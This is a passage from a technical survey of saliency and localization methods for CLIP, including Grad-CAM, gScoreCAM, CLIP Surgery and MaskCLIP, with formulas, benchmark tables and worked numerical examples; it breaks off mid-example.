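The competing categories include hand-picked background classes, according to *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023). Including them helps separate a boat from the sea, but it changes what the map explains. A channel for water could raise the "boat" score but raise the "sea" score even more. The softmax version would then give that channel a negative weight, and the map would hide its contribution to the "boat" score.

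### Why Grad-CAM's weights fail on CLIP

Li and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the same four datasets as the raw similarity map. With ResNet-50, mSC was between 0.8 and 1.9 percent, so the object and the background were about equally bright on average. With ViT-B/16, mSC was negative on every dataset, from −11.1 percent on ImageNet-S50 to −18.9 percent on COCO. Grad-CAM's mIoU with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC was 17.9 percent, barely above the raw map's 17.4 percent.

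Chen and colleagues found that about 47 percent of the channel weights in CLIP's ResNet were negative. The weighted sum of the channels, averaged over 4,000 random samples, was negative everywhere. The channels themselves can't be negative because they follow a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the negative sums come from the weights. Grad-CAM then removes the negative part of each map, which often leaves only small bright areas.

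The cosine probably contributes to this. It ignores the length of the image embedding, so its gradient is at right angles to that embedding:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_I}=\frac{1}{\|F_I\|}\left(\frac{F_T}{\|F_T\|}-s\,\frac{F_I}{\|F_I\|}\right),\qquad F_I\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_I}=0$$

If CLIP pooled its grid by a plain average followed by a linear projection without a constant term, the weighted sums $\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_p$ would total exactly zero over the image. In older classifiers, their total is proportional to the class score. CLIP's attention pooling makes the cancellation only approximate, so a slight imbalance can push most of a map below zero. This is an inference from the formula, not a claim made by Chen and colleagues.

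Chen and colleagues also tested whether the weights favour useful channels. They measured each channel's IoU with the object at thresholds from 0 to 0.95, took the area under the resulting curve, and averaged these areas using each method's weights. The average was 0.038 with equal weights, 0.039 with Grad-CAM's weights, even after they discarded the negative ones, and 0.088 with ScoreCAM's. The IoU was 0.145 for a random channel and 0.76 for the best one, so some of CLIP's channels outline the object well, but Grad-CAM's weights do not favour them.

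### ScoreCAM's masked images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, dropped gradients altogether. Their method enlarges each channel to the size of the image and uses it as a soft mask, so the picture stays visible where the channel is active and darkens elsewhere. The network then scores the masked picture. If $x$ is the image, $T$ the text and $A^k_{\uparrow}$ the enlarged channel, the CLIP version is

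$$M_p=\sum_k A^k_p\;\operatorname{softmax}_k\big(s(x\odot A^k_{\uparrow},\,T)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A channel that leaves the dog visible should give a high score for "dog" and a large weight. RISE works on a similar principle but uses random masks, while ScoreCAM's masks follow patterns that the network has already found in the picture.

The softmax makes all the weights positive, which avoids Grad-CAM's cancellation, but a channel that covers the wrong region still adds to the map. In a tennis photograph from COCO, ScoreCAM highlighted the court along with the racket, and the box around the highlighted region had an IoU of 0.0 with the racket's box. CLIP's channels often respond to more than one thing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found some that respond to several unrelated things and others that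 respond to written words as well as pictures. Adding up thousands of such channels can produce a noisy heatmap.

ScoreCAM is also slow because it needs one forward pass to compute the channels in the last convolutional layer and another for each channel. RN50x16, a larger ResNet version of CLIP, has 3,072 channels in that layer, so it needs 3,073 passes. This took Chen and colleagues 55.8 seconds per image-text pair on an Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card. The still larger RN50x64 has 4,096 channels.

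### gScoreCAM's selection of channels

Chen and colleagues designed gScoreCAM to avoid most of these passes and to remove some of the noise:

1. Run the image and text through CLIP once and keep the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Run one backward pass and average the gradient of each channel over the grid.
3. Keep the 300 channels with the highest average gradients.
4. Use each of these channels to mask the image, and compute CLIP's score for every masked image.
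5. Add up the 300 channels, weighted by those scores as in ScoreCAM.

The average gradient in step 2 is Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k$. Grad-CAM uses it to set how much each channel adds to the map, while gScoreCAM uses it only to select which channels to test. Averaging the gradients' absolute values instead lowered COCO accuracy from 20.8 to 20.4 percent.

Choosing channels by gradient adds about two points of box accuracy on COCO, where the 300 highest-gradient channels reached 20.8 percent and 300 randomly chosen channels reached 18.6 percent. Grad-CAM reached 11.6 percent, so most of the improvement over it comes from scoring masked images. The selection matters even less on ImageNet-v2, where selected channels reached 56.6 percent and random ones 55.1 percent.

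The number of channels also matters little once it is large enough. On COCO, 20 channels gave 15.7 percent, 100 gave 19.3, and 500 gave 20.9. Chen and colleagues chose 300 because it takes only 60 percent as long as 500.

### Localization results

The main comparison used three datasets. ImageNet-v2 mostly has one prominent object per image, COCO has scenes with many objects, and PartImageNet labels parts such as a bird's wing. The text was the name of the object, or of the object and part. Chen and colleagues report box accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 for COCO and PartImageNet. For ImageNet-v2, they choose the heatmap threshold that gives the highest accuracy at each of three IoU levels (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), then average the three accuracies.

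| Method | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet | Forward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 1 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 | 8,001 | 166.57 |
| GAME (ViT-B/32) | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 | 1 | 0.26 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 3,073 | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 301 | 7.40 |

All the methods except GAME ran on RN50x16. In the ImageNet-v2 column, a baseline that puts a blurred spot in the middle of every picture scores 52.5 percent without using the image. Grad-CAM did much worse than this baseline, and gScoreCAM beat the baseline by only four points. COCO is a harder test because its objects cover an average of 4.9 percent of the image, and gScoreCAM's box was wrong there about four times out of five.

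gScoreCAM's main advantage over ScoreCAM is speed. It was about 7.5 times faster, while the accuracies on COCO differed by only 0.4 points, and even that lead depends on how one turns the heatmap into a box. The COCO figures above use Otsu's method, which picks a threshold for each heatmap by separating its bright and dark values. When Chen and colleagues instead tuned one threshold per method on training images, ScoreCAM scored 20.7 percent and gScoreCAM 20.3.

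### Crowded scenes and small objects

gScoreCAM has a clearer advantage in crowded pictures. Chen and colleagues grouped COCO images by the number of object classes in them, using images with only one instance of each class. Every method's IoU fell as the number of classes rose, but gScoreCAM's fell least. With four or more classes, its median IoU was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those of Grad-CAM and GAME.

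gScoreCAM also did better than ScoreCAM on objects covering less than a third of the image, while ScoreCAM did better on those covering more than two thirds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ScoreCAM's tendency to highlight large areas. In the tennis photograph, gScoreCAM dropped the court and its box overlapped the racket's with an IoU of 0.649. That makes it a better racket detector, but CLIP may well have used the court to recognize the racket, and a localization test can't show whether gScoreCAM removed noise or part of the explanation.

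gScoreCAM's advantage extends from compact objects to scenery. On ten kinds of scenery from another dataset, ADE20K, including sky, sea and road, it reached an average IoU of 0.216 with RN50x16, compared with 0.190 for ScoreCAM and 0.141 for Grad-CAM. Highlighting the surroundings is correct when the text names part of them, so this is some evidence that the map depends on the text instead of always highlighting whatever stands out.

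Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, tested the same methods independently on paintings. She also used RN50x16, and chose the heatmap threshold that gave each method its best result. On ArtDL, a collection with labelled saints and their attributes, the percentages of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3 were:

| Method | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
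|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10.6 | 38.5 | 27.9 |
| ScoreCAM | 6.7 | 30.6 | 64.6 |
| gScoreCAM | 8.9 | 36.8 | 66.3 |

gScoreCAM again beat ScoreCAM on small objects, which here means objects covering less than 1 percent of the picture. Grad-CAM was slightly better than both on small and medium objects but did far worse on large ones. This fits its habit of leaving only small bright areas, which can't fill the box of a large figure. Its map is therefore not always in the wrong place. It did lose its lead on medium objects, though, when Schneider required an IoU of 0.5.

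Schneider also asked 33 people to mark the relevant part of a painting and then rank the heatmaps by how well they matched that part. ScoreCAM ranked in the top three, gScoreCAM did well with slightly more variation, and Grad-CAM ranked near the bottom.

### The difference between ResNets and transformers

The CLIP Surgery paper ran gScoreCAM on both kinds of encoder. The table gives mSC in percent, with mIoU in brackets.

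| Method and encoder | ImageNet-S50 | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 1.3 (34.4) | 1.8 (22.9) | 0.8 (19.9) | 1.9 (13.1) |
| gScoreCAM, ResNet-50 | 33.8 (62.2) | 33.7 (48.5) | 23.3 (34.7) | 13.3 (13.0) |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 | −11.1 (28.6) | −14.5 (17.9) | −14.7 (16.0) | −18.9 (9.9) |
| gScoreCAM, ViT-B/16 | 7.5 (24.8) | 1.6 (11.3) | 0.4 (13.3) | 4.5 (13.6) |

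On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-50, gScoreCAM scores 33.7 percent and the raw similarity map scores −27.9 percent. CLIP can therefore produce maps that favour the object without retraining or any change to its attention. The channels before attention pooling already contain the object's location, and CLIP's scores on masked images are enough to identify the useful channels.

On COCO with ResNet-50, the mIoU of 13.0 percent is surprisingly close to the raw map's 10.5 percent. ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid is coarse for small objects, which may be part of the reason, and Chen and colleagues used a larger network with a 12 by 12 grid. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, though, because CLIP Surgery reached 29.2 percent with the same 7 by 7 grid.

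On ViT-B/16, gScoreCAM barely separates the object from the background. Its mIoU on ImageNet-S50 is 24.8 percent, below the raw map's 27.9 percent. If Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image, as in their earlier work, no method should score below a mask of the whole image. They may have processed these maps differently, so mSC is the safer comparison. The mSC values for gScoreCAM are slightly positive, an improvement on Grad-CAM.

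Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness and list it among gScoreCAM's limitations. With ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM scored 45.3 percent on ImageNet-v2, lower than the score for a blurred spot in the middle of the image. On COCO, it scored 12.7 percent according to their main paper and 10.1 percent according to their appendix, both far below the 20.8 percent it scored with RN50x16.

They don't explain the weakness in detail, but the method depends on each channel being a usable mask. In a ResNet, channel values are never negative, and many channels pick out a region. A transformer's token values can be negative, and multiplying pixels by a negative mask doesn't hide them in the ordinary sense. If a few patches store information about the whole image, a channel may also have extreme values at those patches and leave only small pieces of background visible. Either problem would make the masked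 image's score a poor guide to the channel's importance.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues showed that sticking a paper labeled "iPod" on an apple makes CLIP misclassify it. In the example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the probability of "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, fell from 85.6 to 0.1 percent, and the probability of "iPod" rose from 0.4 to 99.7 percent. When Chen and colleagues ran gScoreCAM with different texts, it highlighted different regions for the apple, the "iPod" label and the background. They conclude that CLIP could tell these apart and gave the wrong answer only because the test required a single label for a scene with several objects.

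Rohin Shah had suggested something similar in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought CLIP might well represent an apple with a piece of paper on it, but that choosing among single class names hid this. Gwern Branwen replied with links to demonstrations that better-worded texts greatly reduce the effect.

The heatmaps are weaker evidence for this than the rewording. gScoreCAM gets its weights by masking the image, and a mask that hides the paper leaves a picture of an apple. A high "Granny Smith" score for that picture shows that CLIP recognizes an apple without a label, which the 85.6 percent already showed. The masked scores don't show how the apple and the writing combine when both are visible. The map for "iPod" is also ambiguous, because the photograph contains no iPod. Highlighting the paper shows that CLIP connects the written word with the text prompt, but not that it can tell the word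 from the device.

The probabilities also don't show whether adding the paper lowered the image's cosine with "Granny Smith". At a temperature of 0.01, "iPod" needs a cosine only about 0.07 higher to win by 99.7 to 0.1 percent. That gap could appear because the "iPod" cosine rose while the "Granny Smith" cosine stayed the same, or because the "Granny Smith" cosine collapsed. Comparing the "Granny Smith" cosine before and after adding the paper would separate these possibilities, which the rescaled heatmaps can't do. If Chen and colleagues are right, it should hardly change, and a text describing both the apple and the paper should score higher than "iPod" alone.

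Writing in an image also seems to influence CLIP more than an ordinary second object does. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. When the name was correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues' heatmaps of the apple may also come from a different network than the one that mistook it for an iPod. They used RN50x16 for nearly all their experiments, while OpenAI's team did its research on RN50x4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

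## CLIP Surgery

Unlike gScoreCAM, CLIP Surgery works well with both kinds of CLIP encoder and needs only one forward pass. *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes back to the similarity map and changes how CLIP computes the patch outputs behind it, without any training. The method's two parts are architecture surgery, which changes the attention to stop background highlighting, and feature surgery, which removes scattered bright spots that appear in much the same places whatever the text.

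### Attention between unlike patches

Li and colleagues trace background highlighting to the query and key projections. In CLIP's last layer, the query of a patch on a dog often matches the keys of grass patches best. The dog and grass patches then take in each other's features. Li and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which never supervised attention between patches.

In the journal version of the paper, Li and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the object. For each label in an image, they took the patch with the highest value on the similarity map and averaged its last-layer attention weights $A_p$ over the heads. If $G_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the measure is

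$$\mathrm{mFSR}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{classes}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{images}}\;\frac{\sum_p A_p\,G_p}{\sum_p A_p}$$

With CLIP's own attention, few samples put a large share of attention on the object. With the replacement described below, most do.

The choice of patch complicates this evidence. The highest-valued patch on an inverted map is usually in the background, and a background patch that attends to other background patches is attending to similar regions. If each kind of attention was tested at the top patch of its own map, CLIP's attention would score badly partly because its patch was in the background instead of on the object.

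A simple model shows how much misdirected attention the explanation needs. Suppose that object patches carry only object features, that background patches carry only background features, and that the text matches only object features. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention that an object patch gives to the background, and $\gamma$ the share that a background patch gives to the object. Leaving out normalization and the token's own running total, the matches with the text after the attention step are

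$$\text{object patch: }1-\alpha,\qquad \text{background patch: }\gamma$$

The map highlights the background only if $\alpha+\gamma>1$. If every patch attends to the same places, then $\gamma=1-\alpha$ and the map is flat. Highlighting the background therefore requires patches to attend preferentially to regions unlike their own, and scattered attention alone is not enough. Li and colleagues' example images show such a preference, but measuring $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ over all patches would test for it more directly.

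### Feed-forward layers and wrong labels

Li and colleagues also examined what each attention and feed-forward step adds to the class token. They passed each addition through CLIP's final projection and computed its cosine similarity with the text embeddings of the labels present in the image. On PASCAL VOC with ViT-B/16, the cosines for the attention steps were closer to that of the final image embedding than the cosines for the feed-forward steps were. The first three feed-forward steps had cosines near the average for labels absent from the image, while the last feed-forward step had a cosine of 0.1231, well below that average.

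CLIP Surgery concludes that feed-forward layers push features toward wrong labels, but its measurement doesn't establish this because it includes only each step's cosine with the right labels. If the last step's output had a cosine of 0.12 with the right label and 0.08 with the wrong ones, it would still favour the right label. The measurement also uses the class token, while the similarity map uses patch tokens. The ablations described later, which remove feed-forward steps from the map's computation, are better evidence.

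### Value-value attention

The replacement for query-key attention uses the value projection alone. For a token $x_i$, with query, key and value projections $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, the ordinary attention score before the softmax is proportional to

$$q_i\cdot k_j=x_i^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_k\,x_j$$

Nothing in this expression favours a token that resembles $x_i$. Training can shape $W_q$ and $W_k$ to link any kind of content with any other. Value-value attention, a form of self-self attention, replaces the score with

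$$v_i\cdot v_j=x_i^{\top}W_v^{\top}W_v\,x_j=\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two values. If all values have about the same length, the score is highest when $j=i$, because the angle is then zero. Tokens with similar values come next. The output is

$$o_i=\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\sqrt d}\right)v_j$$

For example, suppose three patches have the made-up values $(2,0)$ for a dog's head, $(1.8,0.6)$ for its body and $(0,2)$ for grass. Without the factor $\sqrt d$, the head's scores with the three patches are 4, 3.6 and 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. The output for the head patch is therefore mostly its own content, with some from the body and almost none from the grass.

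This step changes only the weights used to mix the values CLIP already computes. It groups similar patches without using the text, and the cosine similarity with the text then determines which group is bright. A token whose value vector is unusually long can still draw attention from dissimilar patches, because the attention score is a dot product rather than a cosine.

### Dual paths

Changing the attention in one layer alters the input to the next. If CLIP Surgery made the change in several layers in a row, the later ones would receive tokens unlike any they met in training. Li and colleagues avoid this with two paths. The original path runs exactly as before and produces the tokens $x_i$ that enter each block $i$. A second path starts at block $d$ and collects value-value attention outputs:

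$$\hat x_{d+1}=x_d+f_{vv}(x_d),\qquad \hat x_{i+1}=\hat x_i+f_{vv}(x_i)\quad\text{for } i>d$$

Here $f_{vv}$ is value-value attention followed by the block's own output projection. Unrolled over a network of $L$ blocks, this becomes

$$\hat x_{L+1}=x_d+\sum_{i=d}^{L}f_{vv}(x_i)$$

Each modified attention step takes its input from the original path, so errors don't build up from block to block. The second path leaves out the feed-forward steps, and nothing from it returns to the original path. CLIP's final normalization and projection then turn $\hat x_{L+1}$ into patch embeddings for the heatmap.

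Li and colleagues set the starting block to $d=7$, which sums the last six attention outputs in the twelve-block ViT-B/16. Moving the starting block anywhere from 1 to 10 changed mSC on COCO by only 0.42 points. In a CLIP ResNet, the second path contains only the attention pooling.

### Feature surgery

The corrected maps still have bright spots in irrelevant places. Li and colleagues attribute them to features that all labels share, which they call redundant. The spots look much the same across labels and in the map for an empty string, and a numerical measure of distance on PASCAL Context confirms the resemblance. If the spots marked related context, such as a lake in a map for "boat", or reflected a wrong prediction, they should differ between labels.

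CLIP Surgery removes this shared part in four steps. Let $\hat F_{ic}$ be channel $c$ of patch $i$'s embedding and $\hat F_{tc}$ the same channel of label $t$'s embedding, with both embeddings scaled to length one, and let $N$ be the number of labels.

1. Multiply the embeddings channel by channel, $m_{itc}=\hat F_{ic}\hat F_{tc}$. The sum over channels is the ordinary cosine.
2. Give more weight to labels that match the whole image. Take $s_t$ as the softmax over labels of $\tau\cos(F_I,F_t)$, with $\tau=2$, and set $w_t=s_t/\operatorname{mean}(s)$.
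3. Estimate the part shared by all labels, $r_{ic}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t w_t\,m_{itc}$.
4. Subtract it and add up the channels, $S_{it}=\sum_c(m_{itc}-r_{ic})$.

The result has a simpler form. The $s_t$ sum to one, so their mean is $1/N$ and $w_t/N=s_t$. Therefore

$$S_{it}=\cos(F_i,F_t)-\sum_{u}s_u\cos(F_i,F_u)$$

Feature surgery takes each patch's cosine similarity with a label and subtracts that patch's weighted average over all the labels, so a patch that matches every label loses most of its brightness in the saliency map.

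Suppose an image has a dog patch and a grass patch, the labels are "dog", "grass" and "car", and the whole image has cosines of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 with them. With $\tau=2$, the weights $s_t$ are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The grass patch has high cosines with all three labels:

| Patch | "dog" | "grass" | "car" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before | 0.220 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| Grass, before | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.220 | 0.241 |
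| Dog, after | 0.039 | −0.021 | −0.021 | |
| Grass, after | −0.011 | 0.029 | −0.021 | |

In the map for "dog", the grass patch is brighter than the dog patch before the subtraction and dimmer after it. The map for "car", which isn't in the picture, becomes almost flat, although rescaling it to the range 0–1 would still magnify the tiny remaining difference.

The weights in the example are nearly equal because CLIP's cosine similarities differ little and $\tau$ is small. This helps explain why varying $\tau$ from 1 to 10 changed mSC on COCO by only 0.12 points. The list of labels matters more. If it contains "puppy" and "terrier" as well as "dog", the subtraction removes part of what these labels share, including evidence for a dog.

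When there is only one text, no average over labels is available, so Li and colleagues subtract the response to an empty string:

$$S_i=\cos(F_i,F_T)-\cos(F_i,F_{\text{empty}})$$

The spots could also come from the high-norm patch tokens that Darcet and colleagues found, which would be bright in the same places for many texts. Li and colleagues don't test this, and high-norm patch tokens couldn't account for spots in ResNets.

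### Localization gains

Li and colleagues tested the full method on the same datasets and encoders as the raw similarity map, whose contrast was negative in all twenty cases. The table gives mSC in percent, with mIoU in brackets.

| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.3 (66.1) | 44.6 (53.9) | 32.4 (38.5) | 33.8 (29.2) |
| ResNet-101 | 43.2 (65.5) | 44.1 (52.5) | 32.2 (38.0) | 35.5 (29.9) |
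| ViT-B/32 | 36.7 (59.2) | 41.2 (51.1) | 32.9 (40.1) | 31.4 (29.2) |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.5 (62.4) | 41.6 (55.8) | 34.3 (46.3) | 35.4 (35.2) |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.3 (61.7) | 34.9 (54.5) | 28.1 (42.7) | 32.5 (37.7) |

With CLIP Surgery, all twenty contrasts are positive. Averaged over the five encoders, the mSC gain over raw CLIP ranges from 47.7 points on PASCAL Context to 65.2 on PASCAL VOC, and the mIoU gain ranges from 22.1 to 36.0 points. A mask of the whole image probably scores about as well as raw CLIP, so these gains reflect better localization of objects.

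CLIP Surgery's advantage over other methods is largest with vision transformers. On PASCAL VOC with ViT-B/16, its mIoU was 55.8 percent, compared with 48.5 for ECLIP (which needs extra training), 37.4 for RCLIP's simple inversion and 30.6 for GAME. With ResNet-50 on the same dataset, gScoreCAM came closer, at 48.5 percent to CLIP Surgery's 53.9.

CLIP Surgery also benefits from a finer patch grid. Moving from the 7 by 7 grid of ViT-B/32 to the 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16 raised its mIoU on PASCAL VOC by 4.6 points, while the same change lowered gScoreCAM's by 12.0 points and GAME's by 3.5. Li and colleagues still list low resolution as a limitation, because the maps blur small objects.

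### What the ablations imply about the cause

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context.

| Version | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw CLIP | −16.73 |
| Feature surgery only | −18.20 |
| Architecture surgery only | 31.15 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in many layers, one path | −7.73 |
| Dual paths, attention and feed-forward steps | 32.30 |
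| Dual paths, feed-forward steps only | −4.28 |
| Dual paths, attention steps only (full method) | 34.32 |

The last five rows probably all include feature surgery, since the final one is the complete method. If so, the baseline for the last-layer result is −18.20 percent, and changing that layer's attention alone raises it by about 47 points. The other changes add about five more, so most of the inversion arises in the last layer.

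The ResNet results support this. Replacing query-key attention in the attention pooling and applying feature surgery together raised ResNet-50's contrast on PASCAL VOC from −27.9 to 44.6 percent.

Feature surgery alone leaves the map inverted, with an mIoU of 15.86 percent compared with 15.76 for raw CLIP. Subtracting the average over labels would have removed the inversion if the background were brighter only because it matched every label equally. The background must therefore also match the particular labels that are present more strongly. This would be expected if background patches take in features of the object, whether through misdirected attention or because they store information about the whole image.

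The evidence against feed-forward layers is weaker. Removing them from the second path raised mSC only from 32.30 to 34.32. Feed-forward steps alone scored −4.28 percent, which shows that they make a bad heatmap without attention, but not that they cause background highlighting. The −7.73 percent for changing many layers on one path reflects damage from unfamiliar inputs, so it isn't evidence against value-value attention.

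None of this proves that query-key attention links opposite regions. The ablation replaces a harmful mixture of patches with a mixture of similar ones, so the benefit could come from removing the first, adding the second, or both. A control in which patches don't mix at all would separate these effects. Lan proposes that the noise in CLIP's patch features comes instead from the residual connection, which carries each token's accumulated features past the attention step, and removes that connection. CLIP Surgery keeps a residual connection on its second path and still gets a positive contrast, so the residual can't be the main cause of the inversion, though it may add noise.

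### Whether the map explains CLIP's score

In the Grad-ECLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues object that changing the architecture makes an explanation less interpretable. They also object to similarity maps in general, because the maps may highlight features that the prediction didn't use.

Li and colleagues stress that CLIP Surgery copies all its parameters from CLIP and requires no training. They describe the method as correcting an erroneous heatmap. They also say its dual paths preserve CLIP's original output, so users gain interpretability without losing performance.

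Keeping the output intact means that the method doesn't harm CLIP as a classifier, but it also means that the second path, like CLIP's final patch tokens, doesn't affect the score, which still depends on query-key attention. If the class token's query draws heavily on the sea when the text is "boat", CLIP used the sea, and a map built without that query can't show this.

CLIP Surgery builds its map from the same patch values $v_j$ and output projection that the class token's last attention step uses. A patch whose value matches "boat" would raise the "boat" score to the extent that the class token attends to it. The map therefore shows where CLIP has features that match the word, but it leaves out the attention weights that determine how much each patch counted toward the score.

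Feature surgery removes part of what contributes to the cosine for "dog", so the resulting map doesn't fully account for that cosine. In zero-shot classification, though, adding the same amount to every label's score doesn't change which label scores highest. The map is closer to an explanation of why a patch matches "dog" more than the other labels on the list.

Measuring the original score directly avoids much of this problem. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, group similar patches into clusters, block all attention to one cluster in every layer and record how far the image's cosine with the text falls:

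$$\Delta s_k=s-s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine with cluster $k$ blocked. Their method also alters the forward pass, but its heatmap records how the class token's own match with the text responds. It did better than CLIP Surgery on their deletion and insertion tests.

### Segmentation and location encoders

Many uses need only the object's position, so it matters little for them that CLIP Surgery's maps are not closely tied to the similarity score. Li and colleagues used the maps to guide the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network from Meta that outlines an object when a user marks points on it. They marked points with heatmap values above 0.8 as part of the object and an equal number of the lowest-valued points as background. On PASCAL Context, this gave SAM an mIoU of 40.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent using points from CLIP's raw map. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the points'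 accuracy from 79.8 to 83.3 percent but lowered the mIoU to 37.7 percent because SAM had fewer points to work from.

The method has also spread to models that don't take text. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied it to location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Two of these, GeoCLIP and SatCLIP, learned by matching locations with photographs or satellite images, much as CLIP matches texts with images. The researchers chose CLIP Surgery because it needs no fine-tuning and because Grad-CAM on CLIP often highlights the background. They also repeat that the class token's output stays unchanged.

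A location embedding replaces the text, but locations have no equivalent of an empty string. Betti and colleagues instead subtract the response to the North Pole, since most training sets contain few or no images from there. This is a rough substitute because the pole is a real place, and the embedding of a place with little or no training data is hard to interpret. The subtraction may remove features shared by all locations, or highlight whatever distinguishes Paris from the Arctic.

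In photographs, the GeoCLIP maps highlight landmarks, vegetation, street signs and sometimes details such as distinctive lamp posts. The SatCLIP maps tend to highlight roads, shorelines, bridges and stadiums. These are visual judgements, not checked against the models' matching scores by a deletion test or any other method. Betti and colleagues suggest that developers could use CLIP Surgery to find out whether a model relies on irrelevant visual features. That would require maps that faithfully show what contributed to the score, but CLIP Surgery could highlight a shoreline that matches the location embedding even if it contributed little to the score.

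## Other training-free changes to CLIP's attention

CLIP Surgery's results leave open whether it helps to stop CLIP's original mixing of patches or to mix similar patches instead. Several related methods help to answer this, because one of them stops patches from mixing at all in the last layer. Most of these methods are for semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a category name. With CLIP, each patch $i$ gets the category $c$ whose text embedding $F_c$ is closest to the patch embedding $F_i$:

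$$\text{label}_i=\arg\max_c\,\cos(F_i,F_c)$$

A heatmap shows how similar each patch is to one text, while segmentation gives each patch the label of its most similar text, so the labels can be right even when the heatmap highlights the background. For example, if a dog patch has cosines of 0.22 with "dog" and 0.16 with "grass", and a grass patch has 0.23 with "dog" and 0.27 with "grass", both patches get the right label, but the heatmap for "dog" is brighter on the grass. The mIoU scores below therefore don't measure background highlighting directly. They also aren't comparable with CLIP Surgery's mIoU scores above, which come from a separate heatmap for each label known to be in the image.

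Raw CLIP also does badly at segmentation. In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) give the example of a flamingo standing in water. CLIP picked the right categories from a list of ten, but labelled the bird as water, and the water and land as flamingo.

### Removing the mixing between patches

In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) first fine-tuned a segmentation network initialized with CLIP's weights. It worked for the categories in its training labels but failed on new ones. They then developed MaskCLIP, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and removes the comparison of queries and keys from the last attention layer.

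The idea comes from the attention pooling in CLIP's ResNets. For a single attention head, the image embedding is

$$F_I=\mathcal F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal F(v_i),\qquad a_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{\bar q\cdot k_i}{C}\right)$$

where $\bar q$ is the query made from the averaged grid, $C$ is a constant and $\mathcal F$ is the final linear layer. Because $\mathcal F$ is linear and the weights sum to one, applying it before or after the averaging gives the same result. The image embedding is therefore an average of the vectors $\mathcal F(v_i)$, one for each position. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that this average can describe a whole picture only if each $\mathcal F(v_i)$ already describes its own position in a form that matches text. MaskCLIP compares these vectors with the text directly:

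$$M_i=\cos\big(\mathcal F(v_i),F_T\big)$$

In a vision transformer, the equivalent change makes each patch attend only to itself in the last layer.

With ViT-B/16, this raised mIoU from 9.0 to 21.7 percent on PASCAL Context and from 4.3 to 12.5 percent on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surroundings such as grass and sky. ResNet-50 improved by similar factors. The maps were still noisy, so Zhou and colleagues added "key smoothing", which combines the predictions of patches with similar keys. This raised the PASCAL Context score to 23.9 percent, but sometimes spread one category across most of the picture, and in one example it labeled every pixel "horse".

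### Mixing similar patches

Key smoothing combines predictions after CLIP has computed the patch features. SCLIP uses the same kind of similarity inside the last attention layer. Wang and colleagues noticed that different patches in an image often have nearly the same attention map in that layer, so their outputs all describe the image as a whole. SCLIP replaces the query-key weights with two self-self attentions, one that compares queries with queries and one that compares keys with keys:

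$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)+\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys of all the tokens, and $A$ multiplies CLIP's ordinary values. The change adds no parameters.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how these choices affect a patch. The queries and keys match across the object's outline, as in CLIP Surgery's diagnosis. The text "dog" points along $(1,0)$ and "grass" along $(0,1)$. The value for the dog's body is ambiguous.

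| Patch | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (2, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Dog's body | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.4, 0.5) |
| Grass | (0, 2) | (2, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Leaving out the factor $\sqrt d$, the head's query has scores of 1, 1 and 4 with the three keys. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the head's output is mostly the value of the grass. Query-query attention instead gives the head scores of 4, 3 and 0, and weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The outputs for all three patches are:

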